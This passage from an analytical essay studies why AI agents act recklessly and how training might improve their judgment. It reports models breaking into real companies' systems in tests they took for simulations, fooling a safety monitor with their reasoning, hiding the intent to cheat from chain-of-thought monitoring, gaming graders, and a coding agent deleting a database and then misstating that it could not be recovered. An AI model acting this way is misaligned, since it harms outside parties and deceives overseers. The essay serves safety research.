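Momentum mattered too. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder to stay within its task, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The rule and the facts were the same in both cases, so better prediction would not obviously close this gap.

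Mythos 5's internal activity weakly supported the idea that it had unspoken doubts. In 44 of the 234 actions where it referred to a simulation, the English readout of this activity suggested that something was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive.

All the replays begin partway through a session, so the model may simply be continuing what it was already doing. In the longer ones, another Claude model invents the outside world's responses. Comparisons between versions of the same replay are therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

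Biased reasoning can also mislead safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews sessions afterwards, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

### Permission and a way out

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real. When Anthropic paused its session and asked, 89 per cent of its answers acknowledged this, but 75 per cent also claimed authorisation. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the website. In replays, it questioned this assumption only 1.5 per cent of the time. But when the researchers asked who had given permission, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

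The researchers then added different kinds of evidence to see which would stop it.

| Added evidence | Any access to the company's system | Access that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

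More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already believed it, but signs that the model lacked permission made a large difference. Its main error was therefore falsely believing it had permission, which it could have corrected by asking itself one question.

But Opus 4.7 wasn't certain either. When asked to assign probabilities to three explanations, it gave an average of 25 per cent to the system belonging to a real company unconnected to the exercise. A person who saw a one in four chance of harming an uninvolved company would normally check who owned the system before continuing.

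Of the four, the unreleased research model is the best example of a mistake about the facts. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. The researchers later replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, adding to its reasoning a statement that the target was real. It stopped in every replay. When they instead added a statement that the internet was simulated, it never stopped, so its conduct clearly depended on what it believed.

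Even so, the task distorted that belief. Fresh copies saw 66 per cent of the evidence from its investigation as signs of a real system, while the original model saw 31 per cent that way. Without added statements, it stopped within ten actions in 5.5 per cent of replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. If each block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43 per cent of the time, but it might never stop if the same bias carried over from one block to the next.

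The researchers had far more success when they changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up in every replay that started when it discovered its target was gone, but in only 40 per cent of those that started from its later debate about whether the internet was real. Permission to stop seems to work best before an agent has begun to reason its way around the problem.

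### Repeating the behaviour in other models

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, and ran several models through it from the beginning. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

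These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the AI system running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Some of these runs may show only that the models recognised a test. Recklessness in a suspected simulation is still worrying, because the original incidents show how easily a model can be wrong about being in one.

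On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access deliberately, not by mistake. This makes it harder to blame Mythos 5's conduct on one faulty setup, though the case alone doesn't show which part of the model's judgment failed.

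### Agents that do not look ahead

Other agents seem to cause harm because they never consider the consequences. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft, the University of California, Riverside, and NVIDIA tested for this in agents that operate a desktop computer (*Just Do It!?*, 2025). They defined "blind goal-directedness" as pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context.

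They wrote 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns. In the first pattern, a harmless instruction becomes harmful in context, such as sharing meeting notes that also contain private remarks. In the second, the instruction is ambiguous. One task asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose a script by its name without reading either one, and deleted all the files. In the third, the goal is contradictory or impossible, such as turning off a firewall to improve security.

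Nine models attempted the tasks on virtual machines. Another model judged whether each agent intended to pursue the goal blindly and whether it carried out the unwanted action. The judge agreed with human reviewers 93.75 per cent of the time on a sample of 48 runs.

| | Blind intention | Unwanted action completed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 74.0% | 42.6% |
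| Contradictory or impossible goal | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are now old, and the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of how often agents act blindly in normal work.

The script task comes close to a pure failure of foresight, since an agent can't know what a script will delete without reading it, but the agents could have read it. When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to pause before each step and reflect on the context, Claude Opus 4's rate of blind intentions fell from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4 to 44.4 per cent. The instruction added no facts about any task, so apparently many of these agents could foresee the problem but had not tried to.

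Reflection didn't always change what an agent did. One agent, based on OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote that a requested change to file permissions was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a request to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but proceeded because the user had asked. The study doesn't count how often agents saw a problem and proceeded anyway, so it can't show whether this is more common than failing to look for problems.

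The best-known accident involving a coding agent also had mixed causes. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to investor Jason Lemkin's business, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. The agent misunderstood what was possible when it made that claim, but it could have avoided the deletion without any foresight by following Lemkin's instruction.

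### Which part of judgment failed

Most of these cases involve more than one failure, but they differ in which repair would probably have helped most.

| Case | Main failure | Most promising repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running an unread script | Foresight | Inspect before acting |
| Research model attacking a supposed replica | Foresight, distorted by the task | An independent view of the evidence and a way to give up |
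| Opus 4.7 attacking a real company | A false belief about permission, with too little weight on being wrong | Confirm permission first |
| Mythos 5 publishing a malicious package | Weighing, which also distorted foresight | Stop at a modest chance of real harm |
| Mythos Preview hunting for credentials | Weighing or acting | Give more weight to the warning |
| o4-mini applying a setting it called insecure | Acting | Make the action follow the reasoning |

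Work on foresight alone would therefore miss much of the problem. Mythos 5 could recognise a real system when shown the evidence in isolation. Training it to forecast better might not help if it still changed its forecasts to suit its plans. A forecast from a separate copy that isn't trying to finish the task could be more useful, even if that copy is no more intelligent.

Training in restraint also looks promising. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Spillover into raw capability should be small, since learning when to give up probably teaches an agent little about hacking.

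Gating the hacking skill would have limited the damage whichever part of judgment had failed. *Just Do It!?* shows limited skill having a similar effect. The small model Llama-3.2-11B formed blind intentions in 88.8 per cent of tasks but completed the unwanted action in only 17.7 per cent. Shayegani and colleagues warn that such models only look safer. If their skills improved without better judgment, they would complete more of the unwanted actions they already attempt.

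A gate based on measured judgment would have been less reliable. In June, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 on broad measures of safety and alignment, so a gate that relied on those results would have treated the two models as about equally safe. In the later simulated exercise, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did severe harm in 39 per cent of runs, less than half the rate of Mythos 5. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

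A rule that only withheld models from customers would not have prevented these attacks, because they happened during Anthropic's regular pre-release testing. Developers would have to keep models from learning the skill during training, or prove that the test environment is sealed before putting a skilled model in it.

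## Why training on checkable rewards favours narrow skills

Mythos 5 was skilled enough to break into a security company's database, but it did not stop even though there was a modest chance that the company was real. A common explanation for this kind of gap between skill and judgment is that developers train agents with automatic checks, which reward finishing the task and little else. If so, skill will keep growing faster than judgment until developers change what they reward.

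### How the training works

In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, a developer gives a model a task that a program can mark. The model attempts the task several times, and the attempts differ because it picks each word partly at random. The program usually scores each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the better attempts and less likely to do what it did in the worse ones.

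"Better" here means better than the rest of the group. In a widely used method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, each attempt *i* gets a score called its advantage. This is its reward *r*ᵢ minus the group's mean reward μ, divided by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ

The basic version of this training applies a single advantage value to each whole attempt, so it reinforces every step in a passing attempt equally, including steps that added nothing or did damage.

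Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to get a program running again after a failed update. Four pass the tests. Two of these repair the fault, and the other two delete a settings file that another program needs, which the tests don't check for. Of the four that fail, three contain ordinary mistakes. In the fourth, the agent stopped to ask permission because it realised the repair would change a database other people use.

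The rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Every pass therefore gets an advantage of +1 and every failure gets −1. Training reinforces careless passes as much as clean ones, and discourages asking permission as much as writing faulty code.

The numbers can be more lopsided than this. If a share *p* of the attempts pass, each pass gets √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each failure gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If only one of eight attempts passes a hard task, and only by taking a reckless shortcut, it gets about +2.65. If seven attempts pass an easy task and the eighth stops to ask a question, the eighth gets about −2.65. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. This usually happens on impossible tasks, where the right response is to give up and say so.

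A careful pass earns the same reward as a careless one, so training favours whichever approach passes more often. Suppose half of an agent's attempts are careful and pass 50 per cent of the time, while the careless half pass 70 per cent of the time. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so careless attempts have an average advantage of +0.20 and careful ones −0.20. Over many such tasks, the agent becomes more careless. If both approaches passed equally often, the agent's skill would keep rising but the mix of careful and careless attempts would stay roughly the same.

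Judgment would fall behind whether training neglected biased reasoning or actively encouraged it. Anthropic found no single root cause for its models' biased reasoning, but the behaviour appeared in training runs without becoming more common as the runs went on, which fits neglect better than active encouragement.

### What the checks leave out

Someone has to write each check, and it usually covers only the task itself. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks use self-contained tasks, whereas real workplace tasks are often connected to others. Many training exercises are self-contained too. If an exercise contains no other programs, an agent can't learn from it that deleting a settings file might break one.

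This is probably the easiest omission to repair. A program can compare every file before and after an attempt, so damage to files is as checkable as a passing test. But the developer has to include things worth protecting in the exercise and decide which changes count as harm.

Delay is harder to deal with. The company with the deleted backup may not miss its customer records until March, and by then the training run is long over. A test suite that takes a minute can mark 1,440 attempts a day, one at a time, while a consequence that takes six months to appear allows two rounds of learning a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as another case where success is slow to confirm. A developer can simulate the six months, but then has to decide in advance what the company will need.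 When the loss appears, it may be difficult to tell which of several hundred steps caused it.

Some questions have no agreed answer. As Johnson and colleagues put it, nobody would need wisdom if we lived in a textbook. They distinguish checking one's own reasoning, which helps on problems with clear right answers, from weighing conflicting viewpoints. Checkable rewards should teach the first skill quite well, because an agent that catches its own errors passes more tests. But these rewards give the agent little reason to notice that the people who share a database would object to changing it.

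*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experts disagree about one such question, namely which AI safety research is worth doing. Ten researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. After the researchers discussed their differences in pairs, agreement rose to 68 per cent among preferences they held with strong confidence.

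Disagreement like this makes a reward less reliable. If each pair has a right answer and experts find it independently, each with probability *a*, two experts agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 53 per cent then implies that each expert is right about 62 per cent of the time, and agreement of 68 per cent implies 80 per cent. A model trained on the earlier scores would get the wrong reward in almost two cases out of five. Some of the disagreement came from one person misreading a proposal, which more time can fix. Some of it was about whether a technique would work, and in those cases the assumption of a known right answer looks doubtful.

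Expert opinions also take a long time to collect. Four researchers scored each group of 15 proposals, spending 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion. For nine groups, that is 90 hours of expert time, which produced 92 usable pairs after filtering, or roughly one an hour. Rerunning a test suite takes almost no effort. A few kinds of judgment are also easy to check, such as forecasts about the near future, but good records of agents nearly causing a disaster are scarce.

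### How far judgment lags

Baig and colleagues used the 92 pairs to test whether models could predict which proposal the experts preferred. They kept only clear preferences, where one proposal scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale, and estimated that other experts would agree with 77 per cent of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent. Nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on agent benchmarks.

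The errors are more informative than the ranking. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and both the experts and the models were told not to focus on how well it did so. The models often judged by the question anyway. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42 per cent of the models' explanations seemed to rely on it, compared with 5 per cent when the questions differed. Fable 5 got 69 per cent of the 74 pairs with different questions right, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question right. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

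This resembles the disk-space agent's mistake. A model that has learned to satisfy the wording of a request may judge a plan by how well it fits that wording, even when something else matters more. Eighteen pairs are too few to prove that reinforcement learning created this habit, but one would expect the habit after years of rewards for doing exactly what a task specifies.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out after Fable 5, so newer models were not clearly catching up with the experts. But with 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by about ten points either way, which makes it hard to compare models.

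A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the test limited both sides too much, since the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More thinking did help Fable 5, which scored 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent at its highest. The test also treats the experts' judgments as correct by definition. Taste in research differs from knowing when to leave a folder alone, so TASTE is better evidence about hard-to-check questions in general than about recklessness.

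Other tests support this. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research organisation Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

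Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their project to test agents on long, messy work, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers produced by leading agents. These results are good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that it is growing, because one round of testing can't show a trend. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models.

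### Signs that judgment is improving too

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks as well as at tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. Models' judgment can therefore be improving even while it is well behind their coding, and the gap between the two doesn't show which is improving faster.

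*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests one reason people might miss such progress. In the essay, 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce a published AI safety experiment. Judged by whether the experiment worked, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But when scored against a list of 14 requirements, the models improved steadily from GPT-3.5 onward. METR's finding that staff considered no AI-designed evaluation useful could hide a similar gradual gain.

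The essay also argues that a task can look impossible to check only because the attempts are so bad. In 2023, a marker could hardly have distinguished between different models' attempts to reproduce a published experiment. That is a good reason to be careful with the word "unverifiable", but reproducing an experiment has a right answer, whereas better attempts wouldn't settle a disagreement over how much risk to other people is acceptable.

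The strongest contrary evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models design experiments. The model chooses each experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Using the same agent throughout keeps coding skill out of the comparison. *TasteVal* measures taste by how little computing power the experiments need, so a researcher who matches an expert's score with half the computing power has twice the expert's taste. On eight open-ended AI research problems, Claude Opus 5.5's taste was 2.3 times the expert baseline, which was the best attempt by any human expert on each problem. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above the baseline.

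By the same measure, the best models' taste had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. By the models' final scores, however, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no change in trend.

Until recently, designing experiments was a standard example of something that checkable rewards couldn't teach, so this result should make people less confident about what the method can't teach. But each problem in TasteVal has a fixed goal and gives the model a numerical score that improves within hours, which is close to the conditions under which checkable rewards work best.

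In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Models' judgment about how to reach a goal seems to be improving faster than their judgment about which goals are worth pursuing. A reckless agent mainly lacks the second kind of judgment, because it fails to recognise when finishing the task would do more harm than good.

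### Changing the reward

Developers could respond by widening the check. The table shows the same eight attempts scored with two additional rules. An attempt loses 1 point if it damages something outside the task, and gets half a point for stopping to ask when there is good reason to.

| Attempt | Reward, tests only | Advantage | Reward, wider check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pass (2) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.60 |
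| Pass with damage (2) | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.73 |
| Stopped to ask (1) | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | +0.44 |
| Ordinary failure (3) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.73 |

Training now encourages the clean repairs most, slightly encourages asking, and discourages damage. This change comes from the rewards alone, since the algorithm is the same.

An agent can exploit both new rules. If every question earned half a point, an agent with less than a 50% chance of a clean pass would score more by asking, so it would learn to ask about nearly every difficult task. To prevent this, the developer has to mark in advance which exercises contain something worth asking about, and penalise needless questions in the rest. The penalty for damage applies only to damage that the check detects, so an agent might do the damage on a system the check does not cover, or replace the deleted settings file with an empty one of the same name.

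OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker demonstrated a version of this problem in 2025. They penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and continued to cheat.

A rubric reward replaces a single pass-or-fail grade with a list of criteria, each worth points. The 14 requirements for reproducing the experiment would make a rubric, and a rubric for an agent might include looking for a second copy before deleting anything. Because a rubric gives partial credit, it can distinguish between eight attempts that all fail the tests, whereas a model trained on pass-or-fail grades learns nothing from them. Researchers at Scale AI reported in 2025 that training on rubrics produced better answers to medical questions than training on a single overall grade from a model.

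Training with a rubric rewards whatever satisfies the person or model doing the marking. An agent may learn to claim that it looked for a second copy when it didn't, especially if the marker reads its final report but not the record of its commands. A rubric also can't cover dangers that its writers didn't think of.

A model grader is another AI system that reads what the agent did and scores it. It doesn't need a complete list, and it can penalise harms that nobody anticipated. But it needs the judgment that the agent lacks. On TASTE, where the best model agreed with experts only 60 per cent of the time, swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A developer can average over both orders, as Baig and colleagues did, but that doesn't correct a grader that consistently scores plans too highly because they fit the request.

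Training makes such errors worse, because the agent has thousands of chances to learn what the grader overrates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of a finished model, so it can't show which rewards produced the behaviour. But OpenAI is watching for something similar, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded.

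An agent's reasoning can also sway a grader that reads it, as when the Anthropic monitor accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation. Showing the grader only the agent's actions would help prevent this, but would hide evidence about why the agent took them.

The best result so far comes from adding exercises designed to teach restraint. Such exercises reduced biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5 on an evaluation that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic suspects that they explain some of the improvement in its latest models.

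Agents could game these exercises by learning to recognise them. An agent that notices an obvious temptation might behave perfectly in the exercise and carelessly in real work, so the exercises have to look like ordinary tasks, and some ordinary-looking tasks have to contain nothing dangerous. Anthropic also warns that reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

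### Whether the method or the effort is at fault

Much of the lag could exist because developers haven't tried very hard to close it. They have spent years building tests and exercises for skill, and the table shows that the same algorithm will reward care once somebody checks for it. The opposite view is that checks teach only what they cover, so no number of them will produce judgment in situations nobody foresaw.

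An experiment could separate these explanations. A developer would make two copies of a partly trained model and give both the same tasks and computing power. One copy would earn points only for passing tests. The other would also lose points for damaging files and earn them for asking when it should. The developer would then check both for kinds of harm absent from their training, such as exposing private messages or overloading a neighbour's server, in settings the models couldn't recognise as evaluations.

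If the second copy was much more careful about these unfamiliar harms and lost little skill, lack of effort would be the better explanation. If it protected files but was otherwise as reckless as the first copy, the method would be at fault. Repeating the experiment with ten and a hundred times as many exercises in restraint would show whether the benefit kept growing or levelled off.

Anthropic's result supports the case for effort, because the improvement carried over to an evaluation outside the training. How strongly it does so depends on how much that evaluation differed from the training exercises, and biased reasoning is only one way judgment can fail.

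Disputed questions need a separate test. At one usable pair an hour, collecting 10,000 expert preferences would take about five person-years, which a leading AI company could easily afford. If a model trained on them came close to the experts' 77 per cent on new proposals from other authors, a lack of data would mostly explain the present scores. If it stayed near 60 per cent, more labels of the same kind would be unlikely to help.

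## Whether training AI to forecast gives it judgment about actions

Forecasting is the part of judgment that developers can score against actual events, such as election results. Other judgments, such as which research is worth doing, are harder to score because experts may disagree about them. Forecasting is therefore the best test of whether developers can train any part of judgment separately from raw capability. However, an agent also needs to predict the effects of its own actions, which is a different skill from predicting the news.

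### How the training works

A language model's knowledge stops at a certain date, so later events are still in the future for the model. A developer can turn news of those events into questions, show the model only articles from before a chosen date, and reward it for accurate answers.

The usual reward is based on the Brier score. If a model gives an event probability *p*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then:

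Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best average score they can expect by giving their honest estimates. If an event has a 90 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 90 will average 0.09 over many such questions, and one who says 80 or 100 will average 0.10.

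The standard training algorithm, which divides each attempt's advantage by the group's standard deviation, can destroy this property. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way, and 39.3 per cent of its forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90, many of them at exactly 0 or 100. When they trained without the division, the share of forecasts in those ranges fell to 7.9 per cent.

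Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and a model forecasts it four times, twice at 90 per cent and twice at 100 per cent.

| Outcome | How often | Advantage of saying 100%, with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 90% | +1 | +0.005 |
| Event doesn't happen | 10% | −1 | −0.095 |
| Average | | +0.8 | −0.005 |

The division makes a rare, serious mistake count no more than a trivial gain, so training pushes the model towards certainty. Removing it makes the occasional large penalty outweigh the frequent small gains. An agent that could cause rare disasters needs to learn from this kind of penalty.

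### What the experiments found

Turtel and colleagues trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and gave a probability. A second experiment added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested the model on 1,265 later questions, and the comparison included o1, then one of the best reasoning models and probably ten to a hundred times larger.

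| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Small model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1 by a small but statistically significant margin, though the market did much better than both. Part of the gain came from combining seven forecasts for each question. With only the first 10,000 questions and no combining, the best version scored 0.199.

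Yes-or-no questions have a drawback for training because a model can get half of them right for bad reasons. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) therefore used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. One language model drafted about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. Another rejected or rewrote most of them, leaving about 52,000. Creating this training set cost roughly $2,200.

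The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to give an answer and the probability that it was right. When they rewarded it with a version of the Brier score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time, because a low-confidence guess earned almost nothing even when it was correct. Adding a separate reward for correct answers cut this to about 4 per cent. On 302 questions from news outlets absent from the training data, the final model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model fifteen times its size. Its advantage was smaller on accuracy alone, where several larger models scored slightly higher.

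Newer projects train models to research questions as well as forecast the answers. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model to search for evidence on about 2,100 Polymarket questions. The model could use only information from before a cutoff date, and its reward depended on the Brier score of its final forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents on the same question at several dates, so that they learn to revise a forecast as news arrives. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on live questions and bases their rewards on the real outcomes.

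### How models compare with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute expected models to catch up in late 2026.

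They seem to have done so slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with software that breaks each question into smaller ones and looks up recent news.

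The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute accepts that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

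Live tournaments avoid this problem by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The best systems are therefore about as good as the best people, and may soon be better.

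Kapoor and Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Even if they are right, this limit matters less for agents predicting the effects of their actions, since the result of a delete command depends far less on chance than the result of an election.

### Leaked answers and copied prices

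A model can score well by finding the answer instead of predicting it. News sites update old articles, and search engines may rank pages using later information, so a search restricted to earlier dates can still reveal what happened. The questions can also give the answer away, and Chandak and colleagues found that over 40 per cent of the questions they had selected contained the answer word for word. A model trained on the uncorrected questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints.

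The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a market on whether a minister will resign before December settles in June. The minister almost certainly resigned, because otherwise the market would still be open. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when they assembled the data. They also trained the model on each question only once, because by a second pass it would have memorized the outcome.

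Questions from prediction markets carry another risk, because a model that can see the market's price may copy it. In Turtel and colleagues' test, a program that repeated the Polymarket price would have scored 0.151 and easily beaten the trained model. Copying the price can be a sensible way to forecast an election, but it can't help an agent decide whether to delete a folder, because there is no market on whether the company will need the folder.

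### Whether forecasting improves separately

Among general-purpose models, forecasting ability closely follows capability. Lee, Merrill and colleagues asked 24 models to predict events in three simulated worlds in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026). The models' scores correlated at 0.86 with an index of general capability. They also correlated with scores on two other forecasting benchmarks, but after adjusting for capability, the remaining correlation was too uncertain to show that forecasting is a distinct skill. This supports the critics who say that better foresight is simply more capability.

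The training experiments support the other side, because small models overtook much larger ones after practising only forecasts. The lead that specialised work can gain seems modest. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts general models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. His earlier essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that scaffolding is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. In the example of arrival dates above, a speed-up of slightly less than six months cut the risk from 3.9 to 1.5 per cent. A lead that comes from scaffolding also has little spillover, because the model itself doesn't change.

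Chandak and colleagues found that training a model to forecast also improved its calibration on tests of factual knowledge, graduate-level science and general reasoning. This spillover is fairly welcome, because a better-calibrated model can answer "I don't know" more often when it is likely to be wrong. The spillover from training a model to search for evidence is probably more worrying, because almost any agent can use that skill.

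Some skills did not carry over even between types of forecast. In a separate comparison, Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions and another on 20,000 open-ended ones. The copy trained on yes-or-no questions barely improved on open-ended ones, and the other didn't improve on yes-or-no questions. The team's final model, trained on both types, was more consistent overall, but the probabilities it gave an event and its opposite were less likely to add up to 100 per cent.

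Such narrow learning limits spillover into raw capability, but it also makes practice forecasting elections and appointments less likely to help an agent foresee what a command will do.

### Events and the effects of actions

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 old folders, of which 100 held something irreplaceable. Employees checked each folder before deciding whether to delete it. They deleted 800 of the other 900 folders and, by mistake, 4 of the 100 irreplaceable ones.

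A model trained on these records learns that 4 of 804 deletions caused a loss, or about 0.5 per cent. That is an accurate forecast of what happens when an employee deletes a folder. But an agent that deletes old folders without checking them will cause a loss 10 per cent of the time. Statisticians write the difference like this:

P(loss | deleted) = 0.5%

P(loss | do(delete)) = 10%

The first is the probability of a loss given that somebody has deleted a folder. The "do" in the second means that the agent deletes a folder regardless of the reasons people normally have for deleting one. An agent needs the second probability to calculate the expected value of an action. If the freed space adds 1 unit of value and a loss subtracts 50, deletion looks sensible under the first probability, which gives an expected loss of 0.25 units, but not under the second, which gives 5.

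A million more records of the same kind would only make the agent more confident in the wrong figure. In Alexander's political example of the problem, the economy might usually do badly after a certain party wins because voters turn to that party when the economy is already in trouble. People he spoke to at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested adding more conditions, such as the state of the economy before the vote, until the election result is the only difference left. In the folder example, it would be enough to record whether anyone had checked the folder first. But people often don't record such details, and there are no records of actions that nobody has tried.

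Acting on a good forecast can also remove the evidence needed to check it. If an agent predicts that deleting a folder will cause a loss and leaves the folder alone, nobody finds out whether it was right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies forecasts that influence what they predict, such as a warning about Covid-19 that leads governments to prevent the cases. To count as correct, a conditional forecast must be right about both what people observe and what would have happened under conditions that never arose, but only the first can be checked against events.

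### Tests in simulated worlds

Researchers can use a simulation to score both parts, because they can return to the same moment and change one thing. Lee and colleagues paused their simulated worlds, gave the models a written description of each, and then ran each world forward from that point about 1,000 times. The share of runs in which an event occurred approximated its true probability.

Models made forecasts for a simulated epidemic after being told that 25, 50 or 90 per cent of people would receive a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in the final comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, so they could predict some of the effect of intervening. More capable models were more accurate, though the correlation was weaker with the vaccine (0.67) than without it (0.75).

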